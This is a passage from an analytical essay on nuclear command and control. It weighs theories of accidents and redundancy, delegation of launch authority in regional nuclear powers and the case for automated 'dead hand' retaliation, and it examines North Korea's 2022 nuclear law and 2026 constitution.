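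High reliability theory also offers little support for such a machine. Williams and Yampolskiy list the traits that the organisational theorist Karl Weick found in highly reliable organisations, including constant training, careful procedures, backups, and a culture that encourages people to watch for trouble. These organisations also let people close to a problem make decisions, as the commander at Volk Field did, and rely on shared goals to keep everyone working together. The theory could therefore support automated warning used by well-trained operators, but not a system that fires without their approval.

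Williams and Yampolskiy also describe an attempt to reconcile the two theories. After years without an accident, staff find quicker ways of working, and everyday practice drifts from the written rules. This does little harm until an emergency suddenly requires close coordination that staff are no longer prepared for. On this account, high reliability theory describes the years without an accident, while Perrow describes how they can end. An inevitable accident hardly matters if it would take much longer to happen than the system stays in service, but Perimeter was still on duty about 25 years after it entered service.

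### How a safeguard can cause an accident

High reliability theorists count on redundancy, meaning backups that take over or catch the error when something fails. Sagan replies that a backup also adds parts to the system, and those parts can fail in ways of their own.

Sagan's best example comes from Thule in Greenland, where the United States built a radar station to detect Soviet missiles. If the station went silent, commanders would not know whether the link had broken or the Soviet Union had attacked, so NORAD installed sensors there to detect a nuclear explosion. The Strategic Air Command wanted its own source of warning, so it kept a B-52 bomber armed with thermonuclear weapons circling overhead. According to Sagan, no one at the Pentagon or the command's headquarters imagined that the bomber might crash and set off one of its weapons. If it had, the sensors would have given false confirmation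 of a Soviet attack.

In 1968 a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule. None of the bombs produced a nuclear explosion, but the wreck contaminated the surrounding area. The next day, the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a report by the Union of Concerned Scientists. Sagan adds that the Strategic Air Command still planned to send armed B-52s over Thule in future crises.

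The Thule accident suggests a risk in dead-hand systems. Perimeter checks for nuclear explosions and a loss of communications, and an accident with one of a country's own warheads could produce both. If a small state copied the design, a fire or crash that detonated a warhead near its command centre could trigger the system. A timer that delayed launch might not help, because the order to halt might have to travel over the link that the explosion had cut.

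Sagan's 2004 article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* extended the argument to guards at nuclear sites. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* sets out the three ways Sagan thinks extra protection can backfire.

- A common-mode error is a fault that disables every component at once. A second engine makes it less likely that an aircraft will lose all power, but it is also one more engine that can catch fire and bring the aircraft down.
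- In social shirking, people check less carefully because they expect others to check too. An operator may trust the software to filter out false alarms, while the programmer trusts the operator to do it.
- Overcompensation means taking greater risks because one feels protected.

Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, adds that conscientious workers will defeat safeguards that get in the way of their jobs. The officers at Malmstrom, who wanted to be able to launch at once, may have done this.

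Common-mode errors, in which one fault affects several sensors at once, can make false alarms much more likely. Suppose a hypothetical state has three sensors, each with a 1 percent chance of falsely reporting an attack on a given day. If the alarm sounds only when all three report an attack, and they fail independently, the daily chance of a false alarm is one in a million. If they share software with a one in a thousand daily chance of a bug triggering all three, the risk is about a thousand times higher. A 1987 analysis summarised in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018) makes a similar point about real warning systems, and suggests that such errors are more likely during a limited nuclear attack that commanders have misread.

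The risk of a false alarm also depends on the launch rule. If a report from any one of the three sensors is enough, the risk is about 3 percent a day, and adding a fourth sensor would increase that risk. Requiring all three to agree reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real attack. A government that fears decapitation will be tempted by the rule that requires only one report.

Backups may still be useful. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replies that Sagan has shown only that redundancy needs careful thought, and Sagan concedes this. In Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation of a guard force, common-mode errors could make redundancy backfire, and shirking made the problem worse. Overcompensation alone did not cause backfiring. The simplified model was built largely from Sagan's own assumptions, so it shows that his argument is coherent but not how often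 such failures happen.

### Five reasons to worry about new nuclear states

Sagan argues that if the Strategic Air Command had these problems, new nuclear states will probably have worse ones. He gives five reasons, and automation would affect each differently.

| Sagan's reason | An example he gives | What automation would do |
|---|---|---|
| Poor states build cruder weapons with fewer safety devices | An inspector said a rifle bullet could set off Iraq's planned bomb | Leave it alone: software doesn't make a warhead safer to drop |
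| Secret programmes receive little outside scrutiny | South African engineers judged that their first, untested device could not meet their safety specifications | Worsen it: few people could look for mistakes in the code |
| Enemies next door leave little warning time | The superpowers had many hours at first, and less than ten minutes only from the 1970s | Ease it or worsen it, depending on the task |
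| Leaders who fear decapitation delegate launch authority | Iraq did this with chemical and biological weapons in the Gulf War of 1990–91 | Replace the officer's judgement with a fixed rule |
| Political unrest leads to sabotage, fighting near weapons and hasty transport | In 1992 a programmer planted a virus in a Lithuanian nuclear plant's safety computer to earn a bonus | Reduce the number of insiders but give each programmer more power |

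Secrecy would be hard to eliminate. India and Pakistan have openly tested nuclear weapons since Sagan first made this argument, but a state can announce its weapons and still hide its launch software. Blair notes that even in the United States, safety engineers often lacked information they needed to make the weapons safer.

Short warning times make automation both more useful and more dangerous. If software can sort a real signal from a false one in 20 seconds instead of two minutes, a leader with five minutes to decide gains 100 seconds. Using the same software to trigger a launch would remove the leader's time to decide. Sagan also expects poorer states to have less reliable warning systems, so the states with the least time would be automating with the least reliable data.

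Predelegation is a more evenly balanced case. Saddam Hussein authorised officers in his Special Security Organization to fire chemical and biological weapons at Israel if they believed, from what they saw or from losing all communications with the capital, that a nuclear weapon had hit Baghdad. On 28 January 1991, American aircraft bombed an ammunition bunker near Basra. The explosion was so large that the Soviet and Israeli governments, which had satellite data, asked Washington whether it was nuclear. A machine with radiation and seismic sensors might have identified a blast like that more accurately than a frightened officer, and it could not be disloyal. But an officer who has lost contact with the capital can consider whether a cable has failed and decide to wait.

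### The advantage of weapons that aren't ready

Sagan made an exception to his pessimism for the small, disassembled arsenals of some new nuclear states, which he advised the United States and Russia to copy. He wrote that safety problems would "largely remain dormant" as long as such states did not deploy fully assembled weapons. If a false alarm reaches a missile without a warhead, people have to fetch, transport and fit the warhead before a nuclear launch is possible, and any of them can stop to ask questions.

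An automated launch system would give up this advantage, because a launch order can't fire a warhead stored in a depot. To work after the leaders were dead, the system would need mounted warheads, missiles ready to fire and launch equipment connected to the network. This would move the state towards the posture that Sagan wanted the superpowers to abandon. Automated warning and communications would work just as well with the warheads in storage.

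Sagan also worried that American help with weapon safety could backfire if it persuaded new nuclear states that they could safely keep large arsenals on high alert. Automation sold as a safety measure could lead to the same overcompensation.

A government might keep its weapons disassembled in peacetime, then assemble them and switch the system on in a crisis. Perimeter, too, was supposed to stay dormant until a crisis. But crews would then have to perform all the dangerous steps at once, under pressure, having seldom performed them before. The incidents at Volk Field and Vandenberg both happened after American forces had gone on alert, and one of the Volk Field pilots recalled that they had never before flown with a nuclear weapon on board.

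Separate storage carries its own risk, because an enemy who finds the depots may be able to destroy the whole arsenal. A government that expects such an attack may decide not to keep its warheads and missiles apart, however much safer that would be.

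## The conditional view: vulnerability and politics decide how a small arsenal is commanded

A government that feels safe can leave its warheads in storage, while one that expects a disarming attack may want them mounted and ready. Some scholars think differences like this matter more than whether a state is new to nuclear weapons. *Rethinking Command and Control* (2015), a study of nuclear states other than the United States and Russia, argues that "it is the posture—not proliferation itself—that causes insecurity." If so, neither Waltz nor Sagan can give one answer for all small arsenals. Whether an automated system makes a state safer depends on who threatens the state, how its politics work, and what it would do without the system.

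### Few weapons, or exposed ones

In 1997 the American political scientists Jordan Seng and Peter Feaver debated in the journal *Security Studies* whether having few weapons helps a state control them. Seng argued in "Less Is More" that it does, because a small force can have a simple organisation. The United States had thousands of warheads spread across several armed services and continents, so it needed elaborate locks and chains of command. A state with a dozen warheads has few crews to vet and few sites to guard. This is a good reply to Sagan, since Perrow attributes accidents to complexity, and a small force may have little of it.

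Feaver thought vulnerability mattered more. In *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (1992), he described "time-urgency", the degree to which a state believes its weapons must be ready for rapid use. A small arsenal, a small territory and a nuclear-armed enemy all increase it. Leaders who fear losing their weapons before they can fire them have a reason to loosen control, so they may be unwilling to supervise a small force closely even though its size makes it easy to supervise.

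Small forces also tend to become more complex. Christopher Clary, in a chapter of *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022), edited by Vipin Narang and Scott Sagan, observes that many nuclear states first kept their weapons in pieces and later accepted less safety and control in order to be readier. He expects better surveillance to push weaker states further in this direction. He thinks they will store warheads in more places and scatter them faster in a crisis, with armed missiles on the roads and armed aircraft using unfamiliar airfields.

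Seng's argument relies on small arsenals having little complexity, and automation would add more. A dead-hand system like Perimeter needs sensors around the country, links between them, a timer and software whether it controls ten missiles or a thousand, so a state with ten missiles could easily end up with more sensors than warheads.

Software can also fail in ways unrelated to the number of weapons. Horowitz and colleagues give the example of eight American F-22 fighters that lost their navigation and some of their communications in 2007 because of a software fault triggered by crossing the international date line. They also cite an encouraging exception, the space shuttle, whose software NASA's engineers brought down to zero errors. But that took teams of people and a very laborious process, for a program with only about 500,000 lines of code, compared with more than 20 million in the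 F-35 fighter.

A defender of Seng could fairly reply that a launch program for ten missiles might be shorter than the shuttle's, and that an electronic lock adds hardly any complexity. But a perfect program can still act on a bad sensor reading, and a poor state would have to find the engineers. Seng's argument therefore supports simple devices that help a small team keep control, but not a dead hand. A state that built a dead hand could no longer claim simplicity as an advantage.

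### When commanders gain the ability to launch

Feaver had to reason mostly from theory, because in 1992 hardly anyone outside the new nuclear states knew how they ran their arsenals. *Beyond the Rubicon* (Arceneaux 2019) draws on archives and interviews with officials from India, Pakistan and apartheid-era South Africa. Arceneaux argues that every state must delegate control at some point, because crews in the field have to fire the weapons. He therefore objects to dividing states into those that keep control at the top and those that delegate it, and focuses instead on when they delegate. He distinguishes three arrangements.

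- Under delegative control, commanders can physically launch even in peacetime, whether or not they have permission.
- Under conditional control, leaders keep the weapons under central control in peacetime and pass on the ability to launch early in a crisis.
- Under assertive control, leaders hold on to that ability until late in a crisis.

A state may use more than one arrangement. In *A New Framework for Thinking about Regional NC3*, Narang points out that control can loosen as a crisis develops and can differ between, say, a state's submarines and its land-based missiles.

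Arceneaux explains the choice with three variables. A state whose enemy has stronger conventional forces has reason to delegate early, because it may need nuclear weapons to stop an invasion that is already cutting its communications. Domestic threats such as coups and rebellions give its leaders reason to keep tight control of the weapons. Armed forces with a lot of autonomy push for delegation, since they generally want to run their own operations.

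These pressures can conflict, and Arceneaux criticises earlier theories for leaving unclear which would outweigh the others. Pakistan faces all three. India's stronger conventional forces and the Pakistani army's dominance of nuclear policy both favour delegation, but Pakistan's leaders have long feared unrest at home. In a chapter of the same book as Clary's, Arceneaux and Feaver describe the result as conditional control. Pakistan keeps the fissile cores of its weapons apart from the detonators in peacetime, but can assemble the weapons quickly in a crisis. The weapons probably have simple code locks, which technical teams at the bases can bypass.

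Conditional control concentrates the danger in the first days of a crisis. An enemy that sees crews fitting warheads to missiles may think an attack is coming and strike first. Political leaders also lose some control over the weapons just as they are trying to calm the crisis and neither side is sure what the other is doing. A dead hand that stays off until a crisis would have the same problem, because the enemy could see crews readying the weapons without knowing that the machine would fire only in retaliation.

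### What regional nuclear powers have done

Arceneaux and Feaver compared eight states. The table gives their classification and the explanations that they think fit each case best.

| State | When commanders gain the ability to launch | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | In peacetime | Early military influence, then habit |
| France | In peacetime during the Cold War; unclear since | Soviet conventional forces; plans for early nuclear use |
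| China | Late in a crisis | Plans only to retaliate; leaders exclude the military from nuclear decisions |
| Israel | Late in a crisis | No stronger conventional enemy and no nuclear-armed one |
| South Africa (until 1991) | Late in a crisis | Few outside threats; unrest at home |
| India | Late in a crisis | Plans only to retaliate; politicians exclude the military from nuclear decisions |
| Pakistan | Early in a crisis | India's conventional strength; a powerful army; fear of unrest |
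| North Korea | Probably early in a crisis | Stronger enemies; fear of domestic rivals |

South Africa shows how tight control of a small arsenal can be. It had six bombs and kept each in two halves in separate vaults. Before a bomb could be assembled, the president had to send orders to two ministers, who passed authentication codes down parallel chains of command. This is what Seng's argument would lead us to expect, though South Africa could keep such tight control because no major enemy was threatening it.

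Britain and France don't fit the pessimists' argument. They have had longer than the other states in the table to improve their procedures and have plenty of money, yet they have given commanders the most freedom. Britain's armed forces successfully resisted technical locks, and the system stayed much the same after the Soviet threat disappeared. Newness and poverty therefore can't be the main reasons for loose control.

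The evidence doesn't prove the optimists right either. Arceneaux and Feaver note that several states let commanders launch without political approval, at least in a crisis, which pessimists feared. But, as optimists predicted, none of these states has had an accidental or unauthorised nuclear launch.

Their most surprising finding is that the threat of nuclear attack explains very little about how tightly states control their arsenals. China and India both kept tight control despite having nuclear-armed enemies and forces that might not have survived a first strike. Conventional threats explain more. Cold War France, Pakistan and North Korea all feared a stronger conventional enemy and chose looser control.

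These conclusions are provisional. With only eight states, it's hard to separate the effects of at least five possible causes, and each explanation has exceptions. For example, Israel and South Africa both had influential militaries but kept them away from nuclear decisions. Information is also limited, especially for Israel and North Korea. Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, still found little detailed research on the origins of these systems.

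### Would a frightened state accept a riskier machine?

Horowitz and colleagues' prediction about automation resembles Feaver's about delegation. A state confident in its second strike has little to gain from the speed of automation and may not think it worth the risk of an accident. A state that fears losing its weapons or its command system will accept more risk. It may automate more of its warning and launch procedures, or put nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft and submarines that can stay on patrol longer.

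The idea that fear of attack leads states to accept the risk of accidents is old. In 1958 the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter recommended dispersing nuclear forces, making them mobile and keeping them alert so that they could survive a surprise attack. He admitted that this would increase the risk of an unintended war.

Uncrewed aircraft illustrate the trade-off. Crews of the American B-2 bomber have flown missions of up to 40 hours, while an uncrewed aircraft has stayed up for 80. For a poorer state, such aircraft might be a cheap substitute for bombers. But they would have no crew on board to intervene if they malfunctioned or were hacked. In 2011 an American stealth drone came down in Iran. A small state that lost a nuclear-armed drone in the same way might lose a noticeable share of its arsenal to its enemy.

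A government that fears being disarmed would also set up its warning system to miss fewer attacks, even if that means more false alarms, whereas one that could absorb an attack and still retaliate can risk missing it. According to Horowitz and colleagues, China was investing heavily in AI to help its forces recognise and respond to a disarming attack faster.

Horowitz and colleagues expect this but did not test it. Perimeter fits their expectation if "second strike" includes the people who give the order as well as the missiles. China partly fits because it has invested in warning and decision support, but that is not the same as automating launch.

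Arceneaux and Feaver's finding about nuclear threats counts against the prediction. If fear of a nuclear attack didn't lead China and India to trust their officers with the ability to launch, it may not lead them to trust a machine with it. But a ruler who fears a coup might automate because he won't delegate. On this reasoning, the strongest demand for automated launch should come from states that fear both a foreign attack and trouble at home, such as Pakistan and North Korea. The record of delegation doesn't show which interpretation is right, because it includes no confirmed case of a small state automating launch.

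A dead hand is also poorly suited to conventional decapitation, which seems to be the threat that matters most to these states. Perimeter was built to detect nuclear explosions, so a similar system would miss an attack in which an enemy with much stronger conventional forces killed the leader with ordinary bombs and missiles. A small state would need a looser trigger, perhaps a long loss of contact with the capital, which a power cut, a cyberattack or a coup could also cause. Its system may therefore be more prone to false launches than the Soviet one.

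### Four answers to decapitation

A state that fears decapitation can also protect its leaders, delegate authority or leave sealed orders. Each option has drawbacks and can fail in its own way.

| Answer | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened or mobile leadership | Bunkers, decoys, spare command posts and several ways to communicate | The enemy finds the leaders or cuts their links, and no order goes out |
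| Predelegation | More people can start a nuclear war | An officer misreads events, disobeys or hesitates |
| Sealed orders | Forces that can survive and wait, with crews able to launch on their own | A commander wrongly concludes that the government is gone, or the order doesn't suit the war |
| Automated retaliation | Ready weapons, plus sensors and links that work after an attack | The machine launches by mistake, or damage stops it from launching at all |

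Protecting the leaders is the only one of the four options that doesn't let anyone or anything else launch the weapons. Clary's work suggests that hiding missiles can be cheap. In 1999 Serbian forces made decoys from milk cartons, which showed up on radar, and containers of sun-warmed water, which gave off heat. By the end of the 1991 Gulf War, American planners had identified only eight of Iraq's 21 nuclear facilities, even though these sites couldn't move. But leaders are harder to hide than missiles because they have to communicate, and an enemy may trace their signals or recruit someone close to them. Sending them to bunkers in a crisis can also look like preparation for an attack.

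Predelegation is cheap and needs no new technology. In the early years of Britain's bomber force, the chief of the air staff could send the aircraft to attack or order them to a holding area to wait for instructions. The second option is useful to any state worried about decapitation, because it gets the weapons out of danger without a decision to use them. But the bombs had no electronic locks, so Britain relied entirely on its officers' professionalism. A government that fears a coup may not be willing to trust its officers that much.

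Britain's nuclear-armed submarines now carry sealed orders. Each new prime minister writes a "letter of last resort", kept in a safe on each submarine, that tells the commander what to do if the crew loses contact with the country's political leaders. For this to work, the crew must be able to fire without a code from London, and Arceneaux and Feaver report that no technical control prevents them from doing so.

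With both a letter of last resort and a dead hand, a leader decides in advance about a war that he or she may not live to see. They differ in who or what judges that the moment has come. A submarine commander who loses contact has time to listen for other signs of life at home, because an attack on Britain doesn't threaten a submarine that the enemy can't find. A machine on land has to rely on whatever inputs its designers gave it, while its missiles may be under attack. The letter has weaknesses too. The prime minister writes it on taking office, without knowing who the enemy will be, and a commander could mistake a communications failure for the destruction of the government.

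Not every small state could copy the British system. Clary says that all nine nuclear states either have submarines that carry nuclear weapons or are developing them, but some of these submarines are much safer than others. When he wrote in 2022, North Korea had one experimental missile submarine, while the United States had nearly seventy nuclear-powered attack submarines to hunt for it. Sealed orders at a land base would survive only as long as the base did, so the base's commander would have much less time than a submarine commander to find out whether the government had survived.

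Automation is therefore most tempting to a state that can't hide its leaders, doesn't trust its officers and has no submarines that can stay hidden.

### How many false launches are too many?

Whether automated retaliation is worthwhile depends on how many attacks it deters and how many false launches it adds. It pays only if:

(added yearly chance of a false launch × cost of a false launch) < (reduction in the yearly chance of an attack × cost of an attack)

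Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state faces a 2 percent chance each year of a decapitating nuclear attack, and that automation would cut this to 1 percent. If a false launch would be as harmful as an attack, automation reduces the expected harm only when it adds less than a 1 percent chance of a false launch each year. If a false launch would be twice as harmful, the limit falls to 0.5 percent.

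A system just below the 1 percent yearly limit would still have about a 26 percent chance of at least one false launch over thirty years, so the state would only have exchanged one risk of catastrophe for another. The limit would be lower if the government also counted the people its missiles would kill in another country, not just its own losses from retaliation.

Comparing a dead hand only with doing nothing also makes it look too good if the state has another way to reduce the risk of attack. Suppose a mobile command post would cut the annual chance of an attack from 2 percent to 1.2 percent without adding any false launches. Automation would still cut it to 1 percent, but it is now the better choice only if it adds less than 0.2 percent a year to the chance of a false launch.

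By the same arithmetic, a frightened government might accept a riskier machine. If its leaders believe that the yearly chance of an attack is 10 percent and that automation would halve it, they should accept up to a 5 percent yearly chance of a false launch. If Waltz is right about how well a few warheads deter, the true chance of an attack might be more like 0.2 percent, which automation would cut to 0.1 percent, and the limit would be only 0.1 percent. A paranoid ruler who overestimates the threat can therefore follow the rule perfectly and still install a machine that makes his country much less safe.

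Optimists and pessimists also disagree about whether a government would know how many false launches to expect. An optimist can argue that the government doesn't need an exact figure. Its scientists only have to show that the risk is comfortably below the limit, and if they can't, the government will reject the automated system because its own cities would suffer for a mistake.

A pessimist would doubt that the government could tell when to refuse. The estimate would come from the people who built and ran the system, and they might hide its faults, as someone at Malmstrom did. Even honest engineers would struggle to prove such a low rate by testing. Horowitz and colleagues add that leaders will have little information about how a warning system performs in a crisis, and may trust it too much after years of good performance in peacetime.

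How much a government learns about the risk of a mistaken launch will probably depend on its politics. Engineers who can report faults to an independent inspector may at least be able to admit that they don't know the risk. Narang and Sagan worry most about personalist dictators, who face few checks on their decisions and tend to have weak bureaucracies. If such a ruler asks how likely his new system is to launch by mistake, his engineers may be too frightened to admit any risk.

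## Whether small nuclear powers are automating launch

Kim Jong Un of North Korea is the kind of personalist dictator who worries Narang and Sagan, and he has good reason to fear a decapitation strike. North Korea is the only small nuclear state known to have put automatic retaliation into law, and it has publicised drills of its nuclear command system. But nobody has publicly identified North Korean hardware that could launch a missile without a human order, and outsiders infer most of what they believe about the subject from the laws and the drills.

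### The law of September 2022

On 8 September 2022 North Korea's parliament passed a new law on nuclear policy. *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a commentary by the South Korean defence analyst Lee Sangkyu for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, explains that the law's third article gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the nuclear forces. A "state nuclear forces command organization", whose members he appoints, helps him decide whether to use nuclear weapons and carry out that decision. If an enemy attack puts the command system in danger, a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately", following an "operation plan decided in advance". According to *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022), Kim already had sole authority, but the provision for an automatic strike was new.

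This clause fairly clearly responds to South Korea's Kill Chain, a plan to destroy the North's missiles, and possibly kill its leaders, if a nuclear attack looks imminent. A companion plan provides for retaliation against the leadership. *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N Korea nuclear law*, a Reuters analysis published by The Business Standard, reports that Kim cited Kill Chain by name in his speech about the law. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, told Reuters that the basic idea was to warn the United States and South Korea that killing the leadership would not spare them nuclear retaliation. The law can have that effect without automated launch, because it only has to make them doubt that decapitation would work.

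The condition for a strike is also much looser than Perimeter's. The Soviet system checked for nuclear explosions and a loss of communications, but the North Korean law requires only that an attack put the command system "in danger". In 19FortyFive's *North Korea Showcases to the World Its Dangerous Nuclear Weapons Strategy*, Panda takes the warning to cover cyberattacks and conventional strikes that cut Kim off from his forces. A sensor can detect an explosion, but someone has to judge whether a hacked network or a raid near Pyongyang endangers the command system. The wording therefore suits a human decision better than an automated one, though a programmer could define "danger" as, for example, two hours without contact with the capital.

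The law's exact wording deserves little weight, because Davenport describes the parliament as largely symbolic and doubts the law would stop Pyongyang from changing its policy. The law is better evidence of what North Korea wants its enemies to believe than of what its officers would do.

### Two readings of "automatically"

Lee thinks the clause describes a machine, and he considers it excessive to read delegation to officers into the text. He likens the "automated nuclear strike system" to Perimeter. He doesn't claim that North Korea has such a system. He says that depends on the country's level of technology, and he expects North Korea to try to build one in the long term.

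Other analysts think "automatically" means that people will carry out an order Kim has already given. *North Korean Nuclear Command and Control* (Smith and Bernstein, 2022) gives the fullest version of this view and sets out five arrangements that would let a launch order outlast Kim. Shane Smith and Paul Bernstein, two American researchers, spent 18 months on the study, interviewed more than 20 specialists, and finished a month before the law appeared.

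| Arrangement | How launch remains possible without Kim | Drawback for Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | He sends a prerecorded order when he fears an imminent attack | Killing him early enough may stop any launch |
| Devolution | A named successor takes over | The successor may become a rival, or prefer survival to retaliation |
| Delegation | He orders nuclear use, and officers settle the details | He may die before giving the order, or give it too soon |
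| Predelegation | Officers may launch if they lose contact with him | Officers may misread events, and he has admitted that others can decide |
| Hybrid | Officers control some short-range weapons, while he keeps the long-range ones | If the regime broke down, rival factions could hold nuclear weapons |

"Automatic" is a misleading name for the first arrangement, which Smith and Bernstein also call the "button on Kim's desk", because it does not require a computer to decide on a launch. They separately considered whether North Korea might adopt a true dead hand. Most of their interviewees doubted that it would be viable there, but Smith and Bernstein did not rule it out.

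*Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly*, an article on the North Korea website 38 North, returned to the question after the law passed. It judges that the law comes closest to the automatic arrangement. It cites the organisation that has to assist Kim throughout as evidence of humans in the loop, but predicts a planned operation that surviving leaders would not review. Combined with the law, this account suggests roughly the following sequence.

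1. In peacetime, Kim approves a plan that assigns targets to launch sites.
2. In a crisis, he orders crews to fit the warheads, disperse the missiles and wait.
3. Somebody concludes that the command system is in danger.
4. The prepared order goes to the crews.
5. The crews fire everything they can at the targets in the plan.

On Lee's reading, a machine would take over steps 3 and 4. On the other reading, people would do both. If Kim had to send the order himself, a surprise attack that killed him would also prevent retaliation, which the law is supposed to rule out. Panda told Reuters that he expected North Korea to rely on "organizational steps" for the time being. For example, the First Secretary of the ruling Workers' Party might authorise the launch by confirming that Kim had been killed in a war.

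The human reading is more likely because it explains why the same article creates an organisation to help with nuclear decisions, and because North Korea could implement it with the people and radios it already has. This is only partly reassuring, since the officers who receive a prepared order may have no more discretion than the duty officers at Perimeter's last step, and probably have more to fear if they hesitate. According to an unnamed source in The Washington Times (2024), each North Korean army unit down to company level has a political officer, whose agreement the commander needs before acting on his own initiative, and a security officer, who makes sure that the unit does not aim at Pyongyang. A commander who suspected a false alarm would therefore have to persuade at least one other person to join him in disobeying.

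The same supervision probably slows a launch, according to that source, and wastes some of the speed of North Korea's new solid-fuel missiles. Kim could see this as a reason to automate, since an automated system wouldn't need a political officer to watch it, but the people who write its software would need very close supervision.

North Korea might also produce something close to a dead hand at sea. Some of Smith and Bernstein's interviewees suggested that it could send missile submarines out at the first sign of a crisis, with orders to fire at preset targets unless they received a "no-go" message within a certain time. This arrangement involves no automation, but a crew whose radio failed would have orders to fire. Other interviewees thought the arrangement too risky for Pyongyang and doubted that North Korea would soon put nuclear weapons on such vulnerable submarines.

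### How dangerous a preset order would be

Smith and Bernstein rank the possible arrangements by how much each would worry the United States and South Korea. They think the allies should prefer the automatic one, provided that Kim plans to hold his weapons back until late in a war. To protect his monopoly on launching, he would probably keep warheads and missiles at separate sites, under separate chains of command that report to him. The ruling party might hold the warheads and the missile forces the missiles. Sagan admired this precaution in small arsenals, though a dictator might adopt it for reasons unrelated to safety.

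Unfortunately, making everything depend on Kim is the safest arrangement against accidents but also gives an enemy the strongest reason to strike first and kill him. If he expects that, he has a reason to send the launch order "too early" rather than "too late". His forces would then fire all they have, without waiting to see whether the war could still end. Smith and Bernstein ask who could order a ceasefire at that point.

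The law is also hard to reconcile with keeping warheads in storage. Jun Bong-geun, a South Korean professor, points out in APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* that it requires the weapons to be ready for launch "in any conditions and circumstances". He reads this as a higher state of alert than most small and medium nuclear powers keep. He also expects North Korea's safety and security systems to be poor, and thinks the combination makes accidental or mistaken use more likely. If crews did mount warheads in peacetime to satisfy the law, North Korea would lose the protection of storage whether or not it automated launch. But no public record shows how it keeps its warheads from day to day, so Jun's worry and Smith and Bernstein's guess about separate storage are both only reasonable inferences.

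### What the 2026 constitution provides

In May 2026 several news outlets reported that a new North Korean constitution orders an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy kills Kim. They had probably confused the constitution with the country's nuclear policy law. International Business Times UK's *North Korea Vows Immediate Nuclear Strike On Assassination Of Kim Jong Un* described a constitutional "dead hand", but the sentence it quoted as proof comes from Article 3 of the law. The News International quoted the same sentence from the law and called the article "revised", but North Korea's state news agency had published that sentence in 2022, with only small differences in translation. Bulin's *North Korea's constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* made the mistake in its headline but distinguished the two documents in its text.

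North Korea's parliament revised the constitution on 23 March 2026. South Korea's Unification Ministry released a copy in May, and North Korea posted the text on its website Naenara in November. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) translates Article 89 in full from the May copy. The article gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, Kim Jong Un, and says he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces to the state nuclear command organization". It doesn't provide for an automatic strike or mention the leader's death.

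The November text gives Kim the same two powers, command and delegation, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea unveils revised constitution reflecting 'two hostile states' policy*. That article and The Korea Times' *North Korea posts revised constitution online on propaganda website* (2026) both report that the November version largely matches the one from May. The differences they report concern the cabinet and the election of lay judges.

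Analysts disagree about how much Article 89 changed. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, calls it North Korea's first mention of delegation in nuclear command. It suggests that Kim added it because he fears decapitation and is spreading his weapons across more kinds of launcher, some of which may lose contact with the capital in a war. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) considers it "highly probable" that practice has not changed, because delegation was most likely already in North Korea's war plans and in the 2022 law. The institute seems to be right about the wording, though the practice could still have been the same all along. The 2022 law gave the command organisation the job of assisting Kim, and Smith and Bernstein found no sign in it that he meant to pass launch authority to anyone.

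Lee had warned against reading delegation into the 2022 law, but Article 89 now provides for it explicitly. This is weak evidence that North Korea has no working machine trigger. A government with one would have less need to give people authority to launch, although the command organisation might itself operate such a trigger. Park Won-gon, a professor at Ewha Womans University, thinks the new provision could allow a nuclear response to proceed automatically if Kim were unable to decide (Kwon, 2026, *North Korea adds territorial clause, expands nuclear powers*). But the provision says only that Kim "may" delegate. If he dies before doing so, Article 89 alone gives nobody else the power to launch, and his officers would have only the law and its prepared plan to guide them.

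Andrei Lankov, a historian of North Korea, told The News International that the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's leaders in 2026 were a "wake-up call" for Pyongyang. The strikes may well have influenced the constitution, but they cannot explain the automatic clause, which predates them by more than three years.

### "Nuclear Trigger" and the missing sensors

In earlier research describing the period when the 2013 law was in force, Cheon could not tell whether North Korea was still building a nuclear command network or had completed one. Since then, North Korea has held several drills that suggest it has at least part of one.

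North Korea introduced what it calls a comprehensive nuclear command system in 2023, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Pyongyang's nuclear turn exposes limits of Seoul's strategy* (2026). That March, state media reported a simulated nuclear counterattack and praised the command system as "fast, strict, highly reliable and safe". 38 North's *North Korea "Tactical Nuke" Drill* (2023) found that the reported procedures resembled American and Soviet ones and seemed within the country's abilities, but that no open source could confirm them.

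On 22 April 2024 North Korea held what it described as the first test of a system called "Nuclear Trigger". The name suggests a device that fires missiles by itself, but the reports describe something more ordinary. Units practised raising the level of war alert and then launched four large rockets at once, in what NK News calls a test of Kim's ability to control nuclear weapons spread across the country. In Arms Control Association's *North Korea Pledges Nuclear Buildup*, the system appears as a means of switching rocket launchers from conventional to nuclear munitions. A further drill in May 2025 was meant to verify the command and mobilisation of nuclear missiles, according to Arms Control Association's *North Korea Conducts Nuclear Strike Drill*. (Confusingly, some analysts have also used "nuclear trigger" for the power to delegate in the new constitution.)

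Kim took part in the 2024 drill and oversaw the one in 2025, so the drills tested whether his orders reach the launchers. A test of a dead hand would have to show what happens when he can't give an order. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, thinks the country's exercises demonstrate advanced proficiency in command and in authenticating orders. That may be right, but foreign radars can only confirm that the rockets flew. Outsiders depend largely on what North Korea chooses to publish about how the order travelled and how much of the process was automated.

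North Korea has probably automated some of the transmission of orders, but there is much less sign that it has automated warning. Lee calls its early-warning system weak and for that reason expects a national committee to make its nuclear decisions, whereas the United States and Russia have command centres that draw on warning data. His assessment is brief and does not include an inventory of radars or other sensors.

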